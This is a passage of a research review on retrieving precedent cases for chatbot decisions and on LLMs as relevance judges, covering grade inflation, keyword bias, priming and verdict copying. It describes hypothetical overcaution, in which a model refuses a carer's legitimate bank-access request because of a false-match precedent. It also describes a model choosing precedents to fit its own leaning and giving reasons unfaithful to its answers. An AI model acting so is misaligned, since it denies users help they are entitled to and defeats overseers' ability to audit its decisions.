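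Trade-secret law is a narrow field with many published decisions for experts to learn from, whereas people ask chatbots about nearly everything. Separate lists of factors for each topic would be easier to write, and the Washington team's workshops produced something like them when experts named the dimensions of particular seed cases. But whether a game company's advertisers collect data is irrelevant to T, and separate lists for banking and post would prevent the program from matching T with B. Factors that apply across topics, such as "authorised by owner", have to be abstract, so the extraction step has more to interpret.

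A factor's force can also depend on which other factors are present, as holism about reasons predicts. Suppose a user writes: "My mother has severe dementia. Yesterday she told me I could use her account. How do I log in?" This appears to have the same three factors as T, so the brother's case would again require the system to help. But the mother may no longer have been able to give valid permission, whereas people normally sign a power of attorney while they still can. Her condition, which counts in favour of helping in T, undermines the permission here. The developer could replace the factor with "authorised while able to decide", but only after someone notices the problem, and each such repair makes the list of factors longer and extraction harder.

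The overlap scores depend on how finely the developer divides the features. Suppose the list replaces "large loss possible" with three factors, "large sum", "hard to reverse" and "someone else's account", all of which favour refusing and are present in both T and A. A's overlap with T rises from 1/4 to 3/6 and B's falls from 2/3 to 2/5, so A becomes the closer case even though the three requests are the same. A and B also now have three distinctions each, where before A had three and B had one. This dependence on how features are divided is a practical form of Goodman's objection to counting shared properties. The test for binding is more robust, because splitting a factor into parts that always occur together cannot create or remove a binding precedent.

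The third of those new factors would matter most to people who think a chatbot should keep out of other people's accounts altogether. Leaving it off the list favours people with other reasons for refusing A. But because the list is written down, someone with the stricter view can see that no factor represents it and ask for one. The same preference would be very hard to find inside an embedding model.

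## Language models as judges of relevance

A language model can read a new prompt and a stored case in full and judge whether the case applies. It does not need a fixed list of factors, so it could notice a fact that nobody thought to list, such as the Friday court hearing in the previous section's example. It can also state a difference, for instance that the mother in T signed a power of attorney while the mother in case A is not supposed to find out. A cosine similarity of 0.78 does not identify the hearing or the difference between the two mothers' situations.

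Most evidence about language models as judges of relevance comes from web search, where researchers use them to grade passages because human assessors are slow and expensive. The standard test sets come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), whose trained assessors grade how well each passage answers a query. A grade of 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query, and a 1 means it is related but doesn't answer it. A 2 means it contains some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material, and a 3 means it is dedicated to the query and answers it exactly.

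### Prompts and costs

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) gave this scale to nine models in three prompts. The basic prompt asks only for a number. The rationale prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning before giving the number. The utility prompt tells the model to imagine writing a report on the subject, and to rate how well the passage matches the searcher's likely intent and how trustworthy the passage is before choosing a grade.

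All three prompts present one passage at a time. A model can also compare two passages and pick the more relevant one, or grade a whole list. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade up to 100 passages in a single request.

Each comparison by a language model costs money, whereas comparing two stored embeddings costs almost nothing. At mid-2024 prices, Alaofi and colleagues paid $2.63 to grade 4,222 passages with Llama 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4, using the basic prompt. At those rates, judging a window of 15 cases would cost about 1 cent with Llama and 10 cents with GPT-4, and judging a store of 10,000 cases would cost about $6 or $70 for every prompt a user sends. Agichtein and colleagues' figures for Sonnet 5.5 in late 2026 work out to roughly a tenth of a cent per passage when it grades lists, so judging the whole store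 would still cost around $10. A model therefore usually judges only the cases that a cheaper search has returned.

### Three meanings of "relevant"

In a prompt about whether a stored case is "relevant" to a new one, "relevant" could mean that the two cases have the same topic, share the morally relevant features, or deserve the same verdict. For T, a careful judge's answer would depend on which meaning they used.

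| Question in the prompt | Case A (secret look) | Case B (neighbour's post) | Limerick about a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this case about the same topic as the new one? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it share the features that bear on whether to help? | No | Mostly | No |
| Should the chatbot give the same verdict in both? | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer who reused a search prompt would mostly be asking the model whether the topics match. The TREC scale gives a passage on another subject a 0, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would probably discard B and keep A.

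Asking about the verdict gives the right answers for A and B, but it also counts the limerick as relevant, even though the chatbot should help with it for unrelated reasons. A model also has to decide T before it can answer. If people had refused to help in a case with exactly T's features, a model that judged that the chatbot should help in T would answer that the verdicts should differ, and would discard the strongest precedent against its own view.

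The question about features is therefore the right one for selecting precedents, though people who want a chatbot to keep out of other people's accounts would answer it differently for A. A developer can at least make the model name the features it relied on without showing it the old verdict. Hiding the verdict is harder if the store also records people's reasons, which usually reveal it.

### Inflated grades

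Most of the models that Alaofi and colleagues tested labeled far more passages relevant than the human assessors did. The table shows the share of passages that the five best models graded 2 or 3, compared with 33% for the assessors.

| Model | Basic prompt | Rationale prompt | Utility prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 50% | 71% |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 70% | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 59% | 67% |
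| GPT-4 | 53% | 31% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 38% | 41% |

Under the basic prompt, the assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's "irrelevant" judgments but only 56% of its "relevant" ones. A judge like this would rarely reject a useful precedent but would accept many irrelevant ones. Asking for an explanation first made GPT-4 much stricter, but it hardly changed Llama and made GPT-4o slightly more lenient.

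Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found the same tendency in four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Depending on the model and test set, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. They were nearly as confident when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they were right, so a developer couldn't use their confidence to decide which comparisons a person should check.

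Asking for each comparison twice gave a better warning sign. When Yu, Li and colleagues showed the models two passages of different quality and then swapped their order, the models changed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. A system could compare two candidate precedents in both orders and treat a changed answer as a sign of doubt, though this would take twice as many model calls.

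### The pull of wording and length

Alaofi and colleagues noticed that passages wrongly called relevant often contained the query's words, so they tested whether the words alone were enough to cause the error. They built passages of 100 randomly chosen words and inserted the query at a random point. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages as perfectly relevant. When they inserted the query into real but irrelevant passages, GPT-4 wrongly graded them as relevant more often, but usually with a low grade of 1. GPT-4o largely avoided these errors, especially on the random-word passages.

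Yu, Li and colleagues separated wording from meaning by adding one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using its words, saying that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. Another mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together, and a third repeated the query. Most models gave a 1 or a 2 to the passages with the real answer. Gemma graded most of the passages that repeated the query as perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant to the repetition.

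The researchers conclude that models too often miss meaning when the query's words are absent. But a passage that is irrelevant apart from one sentence fits the definition of a 2, so grading it 2 is not a mistake. Better evidence that wording influences the grades is that models could grade a passage higher for repeating a question than for answering it. Case A repeats T's question almost word for word, while B gives T the support it needs in different words.

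Passage length also affected the grades. When Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened passages in a way that was meant to keep their meaning, all four models tended to grade them lower. Lengthening passages raised grades that had started low but could lower grades that had started high. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference. Some shortened passages may have lost useful detail despite an automatic check, but their lower grades suggest that a judge might undervalue short entries in a store where lengths vary widely.

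### Right for the right reason

In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) used Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted every passage that met a searcher's need. They first asked three models whether whole articles were relevant. Search engines had ranked some of the irrelevant articles near the top, and these are the study's closest equivalent to a false match. The table shows how often each model was right on the 2009 test set.

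| Model | Relevant articles | Irrelevant, ranked 1–100 | Irrelevant, ranked 700–800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 81% | 90% |

Llama accepted most of the look-alikes. The other two models rejected most of them, but also rejected about four in ten of the articles that people had found relevant. If used to judge precedents, they would keep out many cases like A but also reject cases like B that retrieval had found.

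The researchers then asked the models to extract the relevant parts of articles already known to be relevant. In one set-up, people had also highlighted about 62% of the text GPT-4.1 mini extracted, and the model extracted about 72% of the text people had highlighted. Llama was least precise when only a small part of a long article was relevant. A power of attorney mentioned once in a long message is also a small relevant part of a long text.

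Saha and colleagues found only a weak correlation (about 0.26 to 0.28) between Llama's false acceptances and an article's word overlap with the query, and they present this as contrary to the findings of Alaofi and colleagues. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the study measured the correlation only among top-ranked articles. Nearly all of these would share many words with the query, leaving little variation in overlap to explain the false acceptances. Adding words to a passage and checking whether the grade changes is a more direct test.

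### Judges from 2026

All of these models are old by late 2026, so a developer might expect newer ones to have solved the problem. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the model. One prompt asked directly for a grade. The other asked for a rating on each of a set of model-written questions that a good passage should answer. The table shows how often selected models gave exactly the same grade as the assessors on the 2019 TREC set.

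| Model | Direct grade | Set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.7% | 52.3% |

Newer versions were not consistently better. On 28% of all passages in the 2019 and 2020 sets, GPT-4o mini's direct grade was right and GPT-5 mini's was wrong. Exact matching is a harsh measure, since a 2 in place of a 3 counts as an error. It can also mislead. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched more of the assessors' grades when it used the set of questions, but its grades correlated less with theirs (0.32 against 0.59).

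The researchers also had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the errors that newer Gemini models made where older ones had been right, and checked a sample of 50 themselves. With the direct prompt, 31% of these errors came from focusing on a single keyword, constraint or side topic, and another 6% came from superficial word matching. The models tested are fast and inexpensive, the kind a developer might choose for thousands of comparisons, so the results don't show how well the largest models judge.

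Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a stronger judge, but it still disagrees with people fairly often. Agichtein and colleagues measured its agreement with the assessors across seven TREC collections at 0.48 to 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a query for the name of a baby nurse, Sonnet mistakenly gave a 2 to a passage explaining that the first name Fatima means "baby's nurse". It did better on a query about cold bridging, where heat escapes through gaps in a wall's insulation, and recognised a passage that described the effect without using the phrase.

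Language models show the same leniency with specialised documents. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared relevance grades from three language models and four expert auditors on regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. The models consistently graded higher than the experts, and Cohen's kappa between models and experts ranged from 0.32 to 0.53.

### What the judge read just before

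When a model grades several cases in one request, their order may influence its grades. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, call one such effect threshold priming. They placed passages that assessors had graded 2 after either highly relevant or irrelevant passages. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4 gave such passages an average grade of 0.88 after four highly relevant ones and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B generally showed the same effect. Llama 2 70B showed it only in the shortest lists and leaned slightly the other way in the longest.

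A list for T might begin with the man who holds his father's power of attorney, an almost perfect match. B would then seem less relevant than the same case would after a limerick. Search results are usually sorted by similarity, so B would tend to come late in the list, after results that share T's wording.

In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) reduced the effect by telling models to adopt a personality. A highly open-minded persona reduced it for Llama 3 70B in all eight set-ups but for GPT-3.5 in only two. The researchers did not check whether the grades became more accurate, and a persona that made the model give everything the same grade would also remove the effect. Judging each case in a separate request is more dependable, though it costs more. Shuffling the list several times and averaging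 the grades would also help.

### Choosing precedents in law

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) comes closer to the task of selecting precedents. It tests 13 models on work that Korean courts might give to an AI system. In the precedent task, a model receives the facts of a dispute and a proposed selection of earlier cases, and judges, yes or no, whether the selection is right. The right precedents are those the court cited in its decision, and the wrong ones are unrelated cases.

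Judging precedents was the hardest of the four tasks. Models averaged an F1 score of 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for judging summaries of decisions. GPT-5.4 did best, with 78% of its answers on precedents correct. Models did worst on selections that tested for a missing precedent. They were right 33% of the time on these, whereas always giving the more common answer would have scored 76%.

Part of the explanation is that some models tend to answer yes. A.X 3.1 Light, a Korean model, answered yes to every statement in the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 97% of them. GPT-5.4 answered yes about half the time, so its errors need another explanation. The models also had to answer in one word, which may have lowered the scores of those that do better after reasoning. Still, a developer would be unwise to ask a model whether a finished list of precedents is missing anything. It is safer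 to ask about each case separately.

The benchmark also includes leading questions, such as one that suggests the lower court's ruling was more convincing. Models answered these correctly less than half the time in the precedent task. A chatbot's user could unintentionally apply the same pressure by writing that a request is just like one the chatbot would normally help with.

### One model as judge and decider

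If the model that selects precedents also decides the new case, its own opinion can influence both steps. Suppose a model is inclined to refuse anything involving someone else's bank account. It accepts A because both requests concern a mother's account, rejects B because it is only about post, and then refuses T because of A. In the record, the decision appears to be based on precedent, but the model would have refused anyway, so the people who judged A and B had no influence on the result.

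Having another model select the precedents may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. A second model could easily judge bank accounts the same way the first did.

The usual defense of model judges is that their reasons, unlike a distance score, can be audited. If the model has to quote the words it relied on in each case, a reviewer can check that those words appear there and see that "both concern a mother's bank account" is a poor reason for following case A. This is an advantage, provided the system keeps the reasons for rejected cases as well as accepted ones.

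But the reason a model states may not be what produced its answer. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab examined errors that newer Gemini models made with the set of questions, and in 18% of them the model reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. A biased judge can also give true reasons. T does involve a larger possible loss than B, and a model inclined to refuse could reject B on that ground every time. A reviewer would notice this bias only by comparing many decisions to see whether the model treats the same difference as decisive when it is inclined to help.

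A developer can test for this by editing the cases. If reversing the verdict recorded on B changes the model's assessment of whether B shares T's features, the model is choosing precedents to fit a conclusion. If changing "mother" to "neighbour" in T changes its assessment of A, the model is responding to surface similarity.

Agichtein and colleagues offer a stricter kind of audit, in which a model writes its criteria for a query as a short program that then grades every passage. A reviewer can therefore read the exact criteria that produced the grades. Writing the programs for one query costs $0.17 to $0.49, and grading is then practically free, so a system could apply them to an entire store. On three of the TREC collections, the programs agreed with the assessors about as well as Sonnet did.

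However, the programs mainly search for words. In the cold-bridging example, every program searched for "cold bridge" or a similar phrase and gave the passage a 0. A program written for T might search for "power of attorney", "authorised" and "permission". None of these appear in B, in which the neighbour "asked me to open his post".

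## How retrieved cases change the decision

A false match that gets past the relevance judge does no harm if it doesn't affect the decision in the new case. The model making that decision often has written rules as well, and could detect that a precedent doesn't fit. In their customer-service study, Yao and colleagues tested how much retrieved cases affect the decision when written rules are supposed to settle it.

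### Refund requests with three near-copies

The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's and eBay's, into five or six numbered rules each, and wrote 310 requests with an AI assistant's help. They kept the 65 requests that the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four attempts. For each of these, they wrote six near-copies that changed one to five details, three with facts that call for approval and three with facts that call for denial. A model then decided the original request, given the rules and three of the near-copies. The researchers could change or remove the near-copies' recorded verdicts without changing the facts.

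In one request, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts. The researchers then added three weaker requests as precedents, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek never approved the new request when these precedents were marked as denied, and approved it every time when they were marked as approved.

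The table shows how often DeepSeek approved all 65 requests. Without precedents, the figure was 51.5%.

| Recorded verdicts | Near-copies whose facts call for approval | Near-copies whose facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |

Changing the verdicts from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, or 39.1 on average.

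The denials in the top right cell were correct, but they depended on details that the new request lacked, such as the running tap, so those cases resemble false matches. A careful reader would see that the denials don't apply to the new request, yet DeepSeek approved only 32.1% of requests when shown these cases with their verdicts, compared with 58.5% when shown the same cases without verdicts.

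The bottom left cell is more surprising. DeepSeek was less likely to approve the new request after seeing three similar requests, all rightly approved, than after seeing no precedents. The approvals raised its approval rate slightly, but the facts of those cases lowered it by more.

### Which models follow the verdicts

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, changing only the details that made each request a close call. In the table below, the verdict columns show how many points approval rose when the verdicts changed from "deny" to "approve". The facts columns show the change in approval when cases that call for approval replaced cases that call for denial, with no verdicts included. Figures in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

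| Model | Verdicts, first set | Verdicts, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
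| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the verdicts, but Opus, Terra and Sol did not. With the second set, Sol moved slightly away from the verdicts. A model's average shift can be near zero even when the verdicts affect its decisions, because opposite shifts can cancel out. With the same set, "approve" verdicts made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

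Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the verdict effect from 39.0 points to 29.1. Telling it that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly, and that it should decide by the written criteria, reduced the effect to 21.8. In a separate test with invented policies, reasoning before answering also reduced the effect, but it was still 37.5 points.

The largest Claude and GPT models were least influenced by the verdicts, but size may not protect against other misleading material. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models European Union legal documents with subtly altered details, such as the date a rule took effect. The prompt allowed the models to discount context that seemed misleading, but they still relied too much on the altered documents, and larger models did so more. However, the tested models were mostly open models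 with at most 120 billion parameters, and an altered law is harder to dismiss than a refund decision that conflicts with the rules on the same page.

The selection of requests also limits the comparison between models, because a close call for DeepSeek may be an easy decision for Sol. Many requests were less balanced than they first seemed even for DeepSeek, which approved only 24 of the 65 requests at rates between 25% and 75% in 34 further attempts without precedents. The verdict effect was 35.1 points for those 24 and 41.5 for the rest, so it was not confined to evenly balanced requests.

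### How close a case has to be

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The verdict effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A precedent's verdict therefore counts much more when the precedent closely resembles the new request.

A near-copy shares both the wording and most of the relevant facts of the original, so the experiment cannot show which of the two makes its verdict influence the decision. The difference matters for a store of moral cases. If the facts matter more, a model would mostly follow good precedents. If the wording matters more, the verdict on case A, the secret look into a mother's account, would influence the decision on T more than the verdict on B, the neighbour's post, would.

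In the same study's retrieval test, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store and had BM25, the word-matching search, choose three for each request. When they removed a request's own near-copies, BM25 had to choose cases written for other requests under the same policy. The verdict effect was then 25.1 points, about four times as large as with near-copies of a randomly chosen request. Closer wording may explain the increase, but cases that share words under one refund policy probably share relevant facts too. When the store included a request's own near-copies, the effect was 71.0 points, so something else about the retrieval test also increased the verdict effect. A cleaner test would show a model T with A, then T with B, and reverse the recorded verdict each time.

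Earlier research had found that similar examples have more influence. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) suggested that the correctness of labels matters little when examples are placed in a model's prompt. Models could keep up to 95% of the benefit of examples with only the inputs or only the set of possible labels, provided the format was right. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that correct labels did matter when the examples closely resembled the new text. They gave two older models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, customer reviews to classify and included an exact copy of the new review among the examples. When the copy had the wrong label, the models repeated that label 73.9% and 81.7% of the time. They repeated correct labels more than 90% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of copying because the models could often have found the right answer themselves.

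A model is more likely to copy an example's label when the example is repeated. In sentiment tests from *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models did not always repeat the label when one of the ten examples was an exact copy of the test input, but they always did when four were. This could be a problem for the Washington team's repository, where a search may return several variations on one case with the same verdict.

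*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models trained only with similar examples in the prompt copied labels more blindly than models trained with a mix of similar and contrasting examples.

Verdicts on unrelated cases seem to matter much less. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, comments or meals after a series of earlier judgments in the same conversation. The earlier judgments shifted the answers by about five points on average, and by more when the model had been unsure. By the paper's formula, "yes" became more likely after mostly "no" answers as well as after mostly "yes" answers, so the result is poor evidence that models follow unrelated verdicts, although Temkit interprets the shift as conformity to the earlier answers.

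### When the facts push the other way

When precedents were shown without their verdicts, those whose facts called for approval led to fewer approvals than those whose facts called for denial. The difference was 13 to 41 points in the six Claude and GPT models, including the three that did not follow verdicts. In the hot-water example, DeepSeek was shown precedents about a cancelled stay and two rentals with no hot water or no running water. It then rejected the guest's complaint in all six attempts, once calling it a "minor inconvenience".

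Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may infer from the stronger cases what a request needs and find that the new one lacks it, or it may judge the new request more harshly because it looks weak by comparison. Suppose a chatbot sees T beside a case in which the daughter also has a letter from the bank confirming her authority. On the first explanation, the chatbot would treat the missing letter as a reason to refuse. On the second, T would just seem less deserving. The first would be sound reasoning only if such a letter were required.

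To separate the explanations, the researchers compared requests that people thought deserved approval with those they thought deserved denial. The effect on DeepSeek was almost the same in both groups (−24.6 and −25.0 points), which fits either explanation. Chen and colleagues found threshold priming, in which a passage gets a lower grade after highly relevant ones. This gives some support to bias, because whether a passage answers a question doesn't depend on the passages before it, so a model has little to infer from them. Earlier research found the same tendency in human assessors. The near-copies of a different request also lowered DeepSeek's approval by 16.7 points when their facts were strong. This too suggests bias, since a model can learn less from those cases about what the new request lacks, but the evidence is indirect.

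Correct precedents can make decisions worse. Three annotators, working from the written policies alone, agreed on an answer for 39 of the requests. When BM25 retrieved cases with their correct verdicts, Opus agreed with the annotators 19.7 points less often than without precedents, and Sol 15.4 points less often. The facts of the retrieved cases are the likely cause, because neither model clearly followed the verdicts in this test. Reversing every stored verdict raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points, but lowered agreement by 23.9 points for DeepSeek, which does follow verdicts. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) argues that an example with the right label can still be harmful evidence for a new decision.

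Checking every stored verdict would therefore not prevent this kind of error. But the policy did not directly settle most of these requests, so the annotators' consensus is not a firm standard of correctness. People might also have changed their answers if they had read the same precedents before deciding. The requests and the store were also artificial, with every description reduced to a short fact sheet.

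### Written rules against examples

Other recent studies find that written rules only partly protect a model from bad examples. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models classify reports of political violence in Pakistan. With written definitions alone, Mistral-7B scored 0.548 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. Adding the 20 most similar labelled reports raised this to 0.774, but a simple vote among those reports' labels, with no language model, achieved 93% of the gain. When the researchers reassigned the labels but kept the definitions correct, the score fell to 0.455, lower than with the definitions alone. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern.

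Precedents can improve on written rules, as Chen and Zhang found with Reddit comments, but part of the gain may come from copying the verdicts of retrieved cases. Copying works well when neighbouring cases deserve the same verdict, but it fails in a repository where changing one detail reverses the verdict.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured how much wrong labels reduce the accuracy of decision models, which estimate how likely each of several listed answers is to fit a given text. When 30% of the stored examples had plausible wrong labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for a model called Jev and by an average of 12.6 points for six others. Jev lost the most accuracy where it had been unsure. In a separate test on easy items, Bodner showed Jev three correctly labeled examples, then changed some of the labels. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points with one wrong label, 11.4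 with two, and 38.2 with three. One bad precedent among several good ones may therefore do little harm, but if all the retrieved precedents are similar and bad, they can overturn even an easy decision.

Removing an example also did less damage than giving it a wrong label. This suggests a relevance judge should leave out a doubtful case such as A, even if the model then decides T with fewer precedents.

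### When following a precedent is right

In the refund study, the model's instructions were to apply the written criteria, so following a wrong verdict was a mistake. The verdicts in a case repository, by contrast, record what people want from the chatbot, so a model that gave them no weight would defeat the repository's purpose. The results for Opus and Sol do not show that they would ignore such verdicts, since nobody told them to follow the precedents.

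Following a precedent can be legitimate, as it is in law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The precedent was persuasive, meaning that a judge may follow it but doesn't have to. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, about 33 percentage points more often than the judges did. The judges gave the precedent little weight and were more influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o behaved more like law students than like the judges. Following precedent more consistently made it more faithful to the law in this experiment, though not necessarily a better judge.

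A developer can make people's earlier verdicts determine the result by taking the final decision away from the language model. In the content-moderation system described in *Case as Judge* (2026), retrieved cases vote directly. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes only if the new post is at least that similar. If no case qualifies, the system refers the post to a person. However, a false match above its threshold counts as much as a good precedent.

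Errors can accumulate if a system also stores its own decisions. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when AI agents retrieve records of their past work, their output resembles the old output more closely as the new task becomes more similar to the old one, and they repeat old mistakes. An agent that answered questions about health records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 task records, 13.0% when it stored everything it did, and 38.9% when it stored only correct work. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that errors can also enter the general lessons an agent writes from its experience. Those lessons then affect its later experience, and so the lessons it writes next.

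If a chatbot refused T because of A and stored the refusal, it would have a new precedent against carers with a power of attorney. The next question from such a carer might match that precedent almost word for word, and no relevance judge would have a reason to reject the precedent.
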